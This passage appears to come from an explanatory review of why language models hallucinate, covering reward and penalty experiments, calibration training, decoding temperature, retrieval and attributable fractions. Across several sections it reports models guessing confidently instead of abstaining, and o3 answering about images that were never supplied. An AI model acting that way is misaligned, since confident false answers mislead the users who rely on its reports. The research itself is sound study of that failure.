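| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Share wrong, ordinary prompt | Score, open rubric with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
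| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. Many users would accept that trade. For all four models, though, a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would reject the check, while one who uses the penalised score would adopt it.

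The penalty accounts for most of this reversal. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still helped every model, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The open rubric makes the test fair at different stakes, since a model that normally abstains can guess when told that wrong answers carry no penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the remedy raised scores slightly under an open rubric with no penalty, for example from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. But abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so under that rubric the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The result therefore doesn't show that a check that makes a model abstain can also raise accuracy.

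Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. They usually abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models of the time responded even less to stated penalties for wrong answers. They tested the models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Uncertainty may be easier to notice on obscure factual questions such as SimpleQA's, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

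### Telling a model to guess

The clearest evidence that a model's policy on when to answer affects its errors comes from a single change of prompt. With the ordinary SimpleQA prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions, answering 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. When Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong answers to 76.7%, or almost ten extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. Nobody retrained the model between the two tests, so its stored knowledge was the same in both.

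The experiment also helps explain why o4-mini and GPT-5-mini ordinarily have different error rates. The difference could have come from either their knowledge or their policy on guessing. When both were told to guess, o4-mini answered 20.2% of the questions correctly and 79.3% wrongly, and GPT-5-mini's results were almost the same. Most of the ordinary difference therefore came from policy.

GPT-5-mini had also tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to answer correctly. Under the ordinary prompt, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. If its replies to those questions stayed about the same under the new instruction, it was right on only about 9% of the additional questions it attempted.

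These figures come from a small model tested on questions it mostly can't answer. An instruction to guess would change few replies on easy questions, because guessing causes errors only when the model doesn't know the answer or can't recall it.

Anyone who can prompt a model can repeat the test on questions from their own field. They ask each question three times, with an instruction to guess, with the normal prompt and with a stated penalty for wrong answers, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a stricter instruction removes many wrong answers and few right ones, the policy is worth changing. If the counts barely change, the model may be ignoring the instruction, as Mohamadi's 11 models did, so the tester should try a consistency check before ruling out the policy as a cause.

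### Experiments that change the reward

A model's default policy comes from training, though a prompt can change it for one conversation. In reinforcement learning, the effect of the reward is easy to trace. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several replies to the same question. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

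Suppose a correct reply scores 1 and everything else, including an abstention, scores −1. If a group of replies contains only abstentions and wrong answers, they all score the same and nothing changes. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions score below average and become less likely, so this reward never makes abstention more likely. If an abstention scores 0 instead, it becomes more likely whenever the other replies in the group are wrong.

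*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions from the CRAG benchmark and testing them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table shows the larger model's averages over all four (Llama 3.1 8B). The last column is the remainder.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With retrieved documents* | | | |
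| None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention scores the same as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention scores between right and wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| *Without documents* | | | |
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstention scores the same as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstention scores between right and wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

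The reward that treats abstentions as errors almost eliminated abstentions. Without documents, the model trained on it also gave more wrong answers than before training. The other reward cut wrong answers by more than half, both with and without documents, but accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower than with the first. Since the two versions differ only in the reward, this is strong evidence that rewards affect whether a model answers or abstains, at least in models of this size.

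The researchers also varied the score for an abstention, which serves as the dose in Hill's gradient. On CRAG, raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers to 15.8% but lowered accuracy by another six points. The gradient is persuasive here because the researchers set the dose themselves.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty for errors while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained mainly on the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

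They repeated the experiment with a larger model on competition mathematics:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

A small penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by about one point. The large penalty prevented most of the remaining errors, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the problems it could have solved. A developer might conclude that abstention loses too many correct answers after seeing only the last row, or almost none after seeing only the middle row.

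### Training a model to state or follow a confidence level

A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, which then suits some users better than others. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training models to report how sure they are. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model with 7 billion parameters give each answer with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward was

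*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence scores only −0.01. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, its average reward is *p*², so it still gains by finding better answers.

The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the necessary passages. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers gave a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the new reward gave 0.03 and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training made the model's stated confidence less reliable, raising calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

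After this training, the model still gives false answers but labels them as doubtful. A false answer marked as 10% likely is no longer a hallucination in the strict sense, but it will still mislead a user who ignores the number. The user's software could withhold answers marked below a chosen probability.

Training one model to follow a threshold in the prompt has been harder. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, varied the threshold at random during training and changed the penalty to match. The model abstained about as often at every threshold, even when it should always have answered. They had more success training the model to state its confidence, which made it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without reducing its accuracy in mathematics.

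*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the earlier failure to a detail of GRPO. The method subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half abstain. The scores are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, or −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. In both cases, the two steps turn them into −1 and +1, so the model can't learn to respond to the size of the penalty.

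The researchers removed the division and scaled down the very large penalties at high thresholds, by more as training went on. A model with 4 billion parameters then abstained on 19% of questions when the prompt set the accuracy threshold at 10%, and on 49% when it set the threshold at 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. With no abstentions allowed, its accuracy was 57.4%, against 58.2% for ordinary training, so learning to adjust to the threshold lowered accuracy only slightly. When the researchers put the division back, the model again failed to adjust to the threshold.

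The method helped much less with obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter model could answer only about one question in twenty correctly, so at a high threshold it should have abstained on nearly all of them. But its accuracy fell short of the requested level by 0.381 on average, compared with 0.389 after ordinary training and a worst possible value of 0.45. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit. Training on mathematics lowered their model's calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model was right only 6% of the time and was still far too confident. Training may teach a model to recognize when a calculation is going badly without teaching it to recognize when it lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

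All these experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters. The effect was in the same direction across several model families and tasks, but a developer can't use these results to estimate how many correct answers a leading model would lose.

### Models trained to reason

Developers often train models to think before answering by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. Thinking can help a model recall facts, as the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. But the same training may also make models abstain less, so it could increase or reduce hallucination overall.

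Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this kind of training makes models worse at abstaining. They trained four models on 40,000 competition problems with an ordinary reward, then gave them questions that have no answer. One question gives the average of some consecutive whole numbers after one was erased, but doesn't give the starting number. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

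Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the four models, replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards. The other three also abstained less often after training, including on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, even though the reward was for solving mathematics problems.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by no more than 5 points, but by up to 10 on one small test. The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

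The 99% should be treated with caution. The study tested accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would get the same score. Recognising that a question is defective also differs from recognising that one doesn't know the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) has its grader label the two separately, as "unanswerable" and "abstain".

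Comparisons of finished reasoning models have given conflicting results. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. In a manual review of 200 cases, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. This suggests a cause other than guessing, since a reward for the final answer doesn't penalise false steps in the reasoning.

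*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally hallucinated less if they were fine-tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. Models that had only one of the two stages, including those that only imitated another model's solutions, hallucinated more. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the effect of the full sequence as still under debate.

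These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments that change only the reward, because the models also differ in their data and training. The effect of reasoning also has to be separated from the effect of the training that produced it. Thinking before answering can help a model find a fact it would otherwise miss, but the reward that taught it to think can also teach it to answer when it doesn't know the fact.

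### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can encourage guessing even when it doesn't reward the model for scoring well. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. If an example gives the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, it trains the model to give a specific date it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to hallucinate. The researchers concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

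Later work suggests how this happens. According to the literature review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one group found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training. Another found that names a model had just learned became more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts.

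If imitation is the mechanism, replacing those answers with "I don't know" should make the model abstain. Wei and colleagues tested this by sampling 256 answers to each training question and changing the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. Without retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53% of the test questions wrongly before any fine-tuning, 75% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34% after fine-tuning with the changed targets.

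Changing the targets also reduced the share of right answers, from 32% before fine-tuning to 20%. On school mathematics, which was outside the training material, the original model had solved 83% of the problems. A model trained this way solved 2% and abstained on 91%, apparently because it had learned to say "I don't know" far too widely. The reinforcement learning version solved 85%, perhaps because its training kept comparing abstentions with the model's own current attempts.

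So a developer should be wary of using a small set of fine-tuning examples to add a fact the model lacks. The model might learn the fact but also become more likely to invent others. The developer could check for this by asking it about unrelated facts before and after fine-tuning.

### Do public benchmarks shape the rewards?

Kalai and colleagues infer that public benchmarks determine how developers reward their models, because developers use scores to guide their choices. They also note that companies publish results on many of the ten benchmarks when they release a model. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI and may have seen such choices first-hand, but the article doesn't document any. No published experiment appears to show that benchmarks have this effect.

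Benchmarks and rewards could also be similar because benchmark designers and training teams independently chose right-or-wrong scoring for its convenience. A program can easily check whether a final answer matches the correct one, but it can't easily judge whether an abstention was reasonable. If that is the reason, changing the leaderboards would do little unless developers also had a practical way to score abstentions in training.

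User preferences may also encourage guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human ratings can treat abstention as unhelpful. Even if every leaderboard penalised errors, a company might still train its model to answer readily because its customers prefer that.

Developers competing on the same benchmarks have also produced models with very different policies on when to abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never abstained on SimpleQA, while its GPT-5-mini usually did. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 now differ widely in their hallucination rates. Public benchmarks may encourage all developers to train models that guess, but a developer can evidently resist that pressure.

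AA-Omniscience penalises errors in its main score, so its release allows a rough before-and-after comparison. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led mainly through accuracy and had a high hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate of all. OpenAI's rate was still very high in GPT-5.5, which came out after the benchmark, but fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra.

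Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain such changes. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions in October 2026, the average net scores differed by only 0.2 points. The developers may have changed the answering policy for other reasons, such as customer complaints, lawsuits or better training methods, so the timing doesn't prove the claim about benchmarks, though it is consistent with it.

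Developers could test the claim using dated records of their own decisions. Each time a team chose between two versions of a model, the records would show which had the higher accuracy, which gave fewer wrong answers and which the team kept. If teams regularly kept the version that guessed more and cited its benchmark scores, that would directly support the claim.

Researchers could go further by giving several teams the same pretrained model and budget, then randomly assigning each team to a leaderboard that scores accuracy or one that uses open rubrics. Each team would choose its own training rewards. The researchers would then test all the finished models on new questions whose prompts don't mention scoring. If the open-rubric teams chose different rewards and their models stated fewer falsehoods in ordinary use, the choice of leaderboard would have affected both. If their models were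 careful only when a prompt mentioned penalties, they would have learned only how to handle the new leaderboard's prompts.

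## Check the effects of sampling, earlier text and supplied documents

Training determines what a model has stored and how readily it guesses, but some causes of hallucination act only while the model is answering. They include the rule for picking each word, the earlier text, and the documents or images that the user supplies. These causes are the easiest to test because a tester can ask the same model the same question, change one setting or input, and count the wrong answers.

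Some of these factors create errors where the model would otherwise have answered correctly or abstained. Others only expose a weakness from an earlier stage, such as a fact the model never stored. Changing the second kind of factor may alter one answer but leaves the weakness in place.

### How a model picks the next word

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Decoding turns those probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 30% is drawn 30% of the time.

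A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how far sampling favours the leading tokens. It changes the probability *p*ᵢ of each token to

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum covers all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, a lower one favours the leading token more strongly, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a chosen total.

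Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of British Columbia, and it assigns a probability of 60% to Vancouver, 30% to Victoria (the correct answer) and 10% to Kelowna.

| Setting | Vancouver (wrong) | Victoria (right) | Kelowna (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
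| Temperature 1, nucleus sampling at 80% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Greedy decoding is always wrong here, and a higher temperature helps a little. If the model had given 60% to Victoria and 30% to Vancouver, greedy decoding would always be right and sampling would create errors. Temperature changes how often the model gives its most probable answer, but it "does not change what the model knows" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, 2026).

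Over many questions, greedy decoding is right more often than sampling if the model is calibrated. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Greedy decoding always picks the first and is right 60% of the time. Sampling picks each answer as often as that answer is true, so it is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so the size of the advantage has to be measured by experiment.

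### Measured effects of temperature

Surveys disagree about which sampling settings cause hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, blames high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Lamba and colleagues blame greedy decoding and low temperature, which can commit a model to a false but probable answer. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, blame both high temperature and overly greedy search. Both mechanisms are possible, but experiments that change only the temperature usually find a small average effect.

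*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, by Roig (2026) of the AI company Kamiwaza, reports the largest such experiment. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts so that a program could check every answer. He then tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions about the documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, and by up to 9 points in a few cases. Accuracy differed by more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

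Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 comparisons, each for one combination of model, document length and hardware type. A higher temperature gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 48 of the 90. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models, but the count does not support this. Three of the four temperatures tested were above 0, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three should have had the lowest rate about 75% of the time, but one did only 53% of the time.

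Many of the differences may also be noise. At temperature 0, one model invented answers to 24.0% of the relevant questions on one server and 21.6% on another server of the same type.

Two smaller tests also found little change in average accuracy at higher temperatures. In *MemoReason* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 69.7% of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.4% at 0.5. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models reason correctly about when a set of facts is complete. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than a point for four models. But two DeepSeek models lost 9.6 and 16.3 points on the part of the test most sensitive to whether the facts are assumed to be complete, so a stable average can hide a large loss on one kind of question.

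*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) shows that a high temperature can create errors on facts a model has stored. The study asked five models factual questions without documents at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell steadily for all five, and some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. This appears to contradict the earlier results, but the study doesn't measure how temperature affects overall accuracy. It kept only questions that a model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could only fall. Its highest temperatures are also well above ordinary settings.

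*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instead selected questions on which a model had confidently hallucinated. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82–86% of repeated answers gave the same false name. At 0.7, a Mistral model repeated it 68% of the time and a Qwen model 72%. The right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of those answers. At temperature 1, the false name was less common, but the text became incoherent and was no more accurate.

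Sampling creates an error when the model's most likely answer is correct but sampling picks a false one instead. It exposes an earlier weakness when the most likely answer is itself false. To tell which has happened, a tester can ask the question ten times at the usual temperature and ten times at 0. If the answers vary at the usual setting and are right at 0, sampling created the errors. If the same false answer keeps recurring, the errors have another cause. Some providers do not let users set the temperature, but ten repeats at the default setting will still show whether the same error recurs.

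Running the same prompt several times and taking the majority answer can also correct some errors. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of five runs in which four replies put a company's profit margin at 18.5% and one puts it at 22%. A majority vote removes the outlier, but it cannot remove a false name that appears in eight answers out of ten.

A temperature of 0 can also make models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly when given long documents. When Roig supplied 128,000 tokens or more, some models did this up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

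### SLED, a decoding method that uses every layer

Temperature works on the final probabilities, but a model computes those in a series of layers, and the earlier layers may contain useful information. Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED), a method from Google Research and its collaborators, uses them as follows:

1. At each earlier layer, SLED calculates scores for the possible next tokens, in the same way as the final layer does.
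2. It compares those scores with the final ones to estimate which token the computation is moving towards, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the clearer ones.
3. It moves the final scores part of the way towards that average. If the final layer gives a token a probability of *p* and the average gives it *m*, the token's score changes by *α*(*m* − *p*)/*T*, where *α* sets the strength of the correction.

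*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a word problem. Ash buys six toys at 10 tokens (a currency here) each, with 10% off for buying four or more. A model tends to write "6 x 10 = 60", because "A x B = C" is a common pattern. Many of the middle layers predict "x" after "6 x 10", where the final layer predicts "=". SLED gives these middle layers more influence, and the model goes on to write "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

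Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy on two difficult sets of questions by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts layers. SLED took about 4% longer than DoLa. The gains vary a great deal with the task. With Llama 2 70B Chat, accuracy at picking the true continuation of a passage rose from 69.1% to 74.0%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 54.6% to 54.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions rose from 59% to 67%. Refusals fell from 17.5% to 11.0%, so the model did not become more truthful simply by refusing more often.

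*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), by a second team, reproduces the Llama 2 results after consultation with SLED's developers and also describes cases where SLED fails. In one, a model using SLED was asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. It correctly stated that the games are for athletes with disabilities, but wrongly concluded that he could not take part. With DoLa, the model mentioned his cerebral palsy but still gave the wrong answer, saying that he does not compete in sports.

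Running the same model greedily with and without SLED can reveal errors caused by weak recall. If SLED corrects an error, the model already had some of the information it needed but didn't recall it well enough under ordinary decoding. The test requires access to the model's layers, which most commercial models don't provide.

### How an early mistake leads to others

Each new word depends on the words before it, so a mistake early in an answer affects everything after it. Lamba and colleagues describe a model that is writing a lawyer's biography, calls the lawyer a doctor, and then invents a medical career.

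Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 began with "No" and then claimed that 13 × 745 makes 9,677. It correctly said no when asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677. When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models apparently made these claims because the first word of the answer required a justification.

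Reasoning models avoid that trap by working through the problem before they give an answer, but they can still make mistakes in their reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more wrong answers when its reasoning contained false facts. This is weaker evidence than planting an error would give, because an attempt that contains a false fact may be going badly for other reasons. But it suggests that errors in the reasoning can still lead to wrong answers.

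*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) plants a mistake in a model's own partial answer and checks whether the model recovers. Five non-reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, reached the right answer on only 24–58% of the school mathematics problems at temperature 0. The conclusion was the same at temperature 0.6, so a little randomness is not enough to make a model correct its earlier mistake.

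Mistakes can also build up when one output becomes the next input. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a Llama model repeatedly translated 30 news articles from English to French and back. At a temperature just above 0, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At temperature 1 it kept falling. A developer who tests only single answers could therefore miss how temperature affects a long chain of automated steps.

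A model's earlier text can cause its later errors, but it doesn't explain the first mistake. A tester can check for this by copying a false claim the model made to support its answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is true. If the model rejects the claim there, the earlier text probably led the model to make it. The tester can also ask the original question again, telling the model to give its reasoning before its verdict.

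### Documents that do not contain the answer

Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This can supply a fact the model never stored, but only if the search finds the right passage and the model reads it correctly.

A model can still hallucinate often when it is given retrieved documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools searched large legal databases, yet they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. The tests date from 2024, so the figures do not describe the products on sale now. The figures include answers that cited a real source for a claim it does not support, an error that retrieval makes possible.

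Supplying a passage can even increase the number of wrong answers. *Sufficient Context* (2025), by Joren, Zhang and colleagues, defines a context as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Google's Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly with no context and 66% wrongly when the context was insufficient. A passage on the right subject seems to make the model answer when it would otherwise abstain.

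Roig later measured how often models invent an answer when the documents lack it. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median model invented an answer about 25% of the time, even at its most favourable temperature. The best model, GLM 4.5, did so 1.2% of the time.

A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still invent answers when the facts are missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions when a single document contained the answer, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions about things that were not in the documents. A company that tests its assistant only on questions its documents can answer would not discover this problem.

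Models usually invented answers more often when the documents were longer, but the size of the increase varied widely. The table shows the rates for three of the models, at the best temperature for each document length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

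The two Qwen models and GLM 4.6 officially accept 200,000 tokens, so a model's advertised limit is a poor guide to how much text it can handle reliably. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the current leading models may do better.

A tester can see how supplied documents affect the answer by asking the same question without documents, with documents that lack the answer, and with documents that contain it.

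| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Abstains without documents, invents an answer with irrelevant ones | The documents create the error |
| Invents an answer in both of those conditions | They expose a loose answering policy |
| Wrong even when the answer is in the documents | The model fails to find or use it |
| Right when given the answer, wrong in normal use | The search does not find the right passage |

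For the effect of length, the tester keeps the relevant passage and adds unrelated pages around it.

### Documents that are false or conflict with memory

A model uses its stored knowledge when it reads a document. *MemoReason* measures this effect by comparing questions about real facts with matching questions about fictitious ones. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 69.7% on the factual questions and 66.5% on the fictitious ones. The gap of about 3 points stayed nearly the same at higher temperatures, so the decoding method did not cause it.

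A model's memory helps when it agrees with the supplied document, but the two can conflict. Pesaranghader and Li call it "contextual override" when the model then follows the document. It should do so if the document reports an interest rate that changed after the model's training ended, but not if the document is mistaken.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on mistaken medical documents. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and had physicians check them. With ordinary settings, the models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered this to 44%, and cut the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant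 difference.

The experiment compares the two remedies well because the cases stayed the same. It suggests that a hospital worried about errors in its patient records should work on the prompt before the temperature. Even with the better prompt, the models accepted a large share of the false details.

When a model repeats a false claim from a supplied document, the error comes from both the document and the model's failure to challenge it. A tester can isolate the document's effect by deleting or correcting the suspect sentence and asking again with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

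### Images that never arrive

The failed photo upload is an extreme case, because the prompt contains no image for the model to misread. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while the newer GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

The image was missing for both models, so its absence cannot explain the difference between them. It exposed a tendency o3 had acquired in training to complete the task even without the image, possibly because the rewards had favoured any answer over none. A hospital or bank that uses an older model could prevent many of these errors without retraining it, by having its software confirm that a file has arrived before passing on the question.

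The tester should send each question both with and without its image. A model that always responds that it can't see an image will pass every test where the image is missing and fail every test where it is present. The questions should also leave out clues, since a chart's title or a question's wording may let the model guess the answer. Running the same pair of tests with a missing spreadsheet or an empty search result would show whether the problem also occurs with other kinds of input.

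## Divide responsibility among causes that act together

Testing a single model often reveals several causes of the same wrong answers. A developer may then want to know how much each cause contributes, ideally as percentages that add up to 100. Epidemiologists have had a measure for this since 1953, but its percentages can add up to far more than 100 when causes act together.

### The attributable fraction

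The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of cases that would disappear without it if all else stayed the same:

attributable fraction = (cases now − cases without the cause) / cases now

"Cases without the cause" means the cases that would remain if the cause were removed, not the cases in a group that happens to lack it. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) warn in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* that a careless definition would let someone calculate the share of heart disease attributable to visiting a doctor.

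Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It cannot produce the answer to 400 of them, either because it never stored the fact or because it fails to recall it. It guesses on 90% of those 400 and abstains on the other 40. Of its 360 guesses, 5% are right, which gives 18 correct answers and 342 errors. On the remaining 600 questions it makes 30 errors for other reasons, such as misreading the question. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that each remedy works perfectly.

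| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it is | 588 | 372 | 40 |
| With every missing fact supplied | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| With no guessing | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| With both changes | 970 | 30 | 0 |

Supplying every missing fact removes 342 of the 372 errors, so missing facts have an attributable fraction of 91.9%. Ending guessing removes the same 342 errors, so guessing also has an attributable fraction of 91.9%. The two fractions add up to 184% because each of the 342 errors needed both a missing fact and a guess, and so counts toward both.

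The same thing happens in medicine. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of lung cancers that develop only because a person both smoked and was exposed to asbestos. Those cancers count towards the fractions for both smoking and asbestos. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) adds up published fractions for five causes of death from oesophageal cancer, from smoking (39.1%) to chewing tobacco (7.3%). The total is 115.8%, even before counting any cause outside the list.

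Overlap helps prevention because people can choose which cause to remove. Several causes can also each account for a large share of failures. For example, even if over 70% of a model's failures are recall failures, a stricter answering policy might still prevent most of the resulting falsehoods.

The two causes in the example have equal attributable fractions, but fixing them has very different effects on the number of right answers. Supplying the facts raises the number from 588 to 970, while stopping the model from guessing lowers it to 570, because the model loses its 18 lucky guesses. An attributable fraction doesn't reflect this difference of 400 right answers because it counts only errors.

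### Estimating the fraction from observed data

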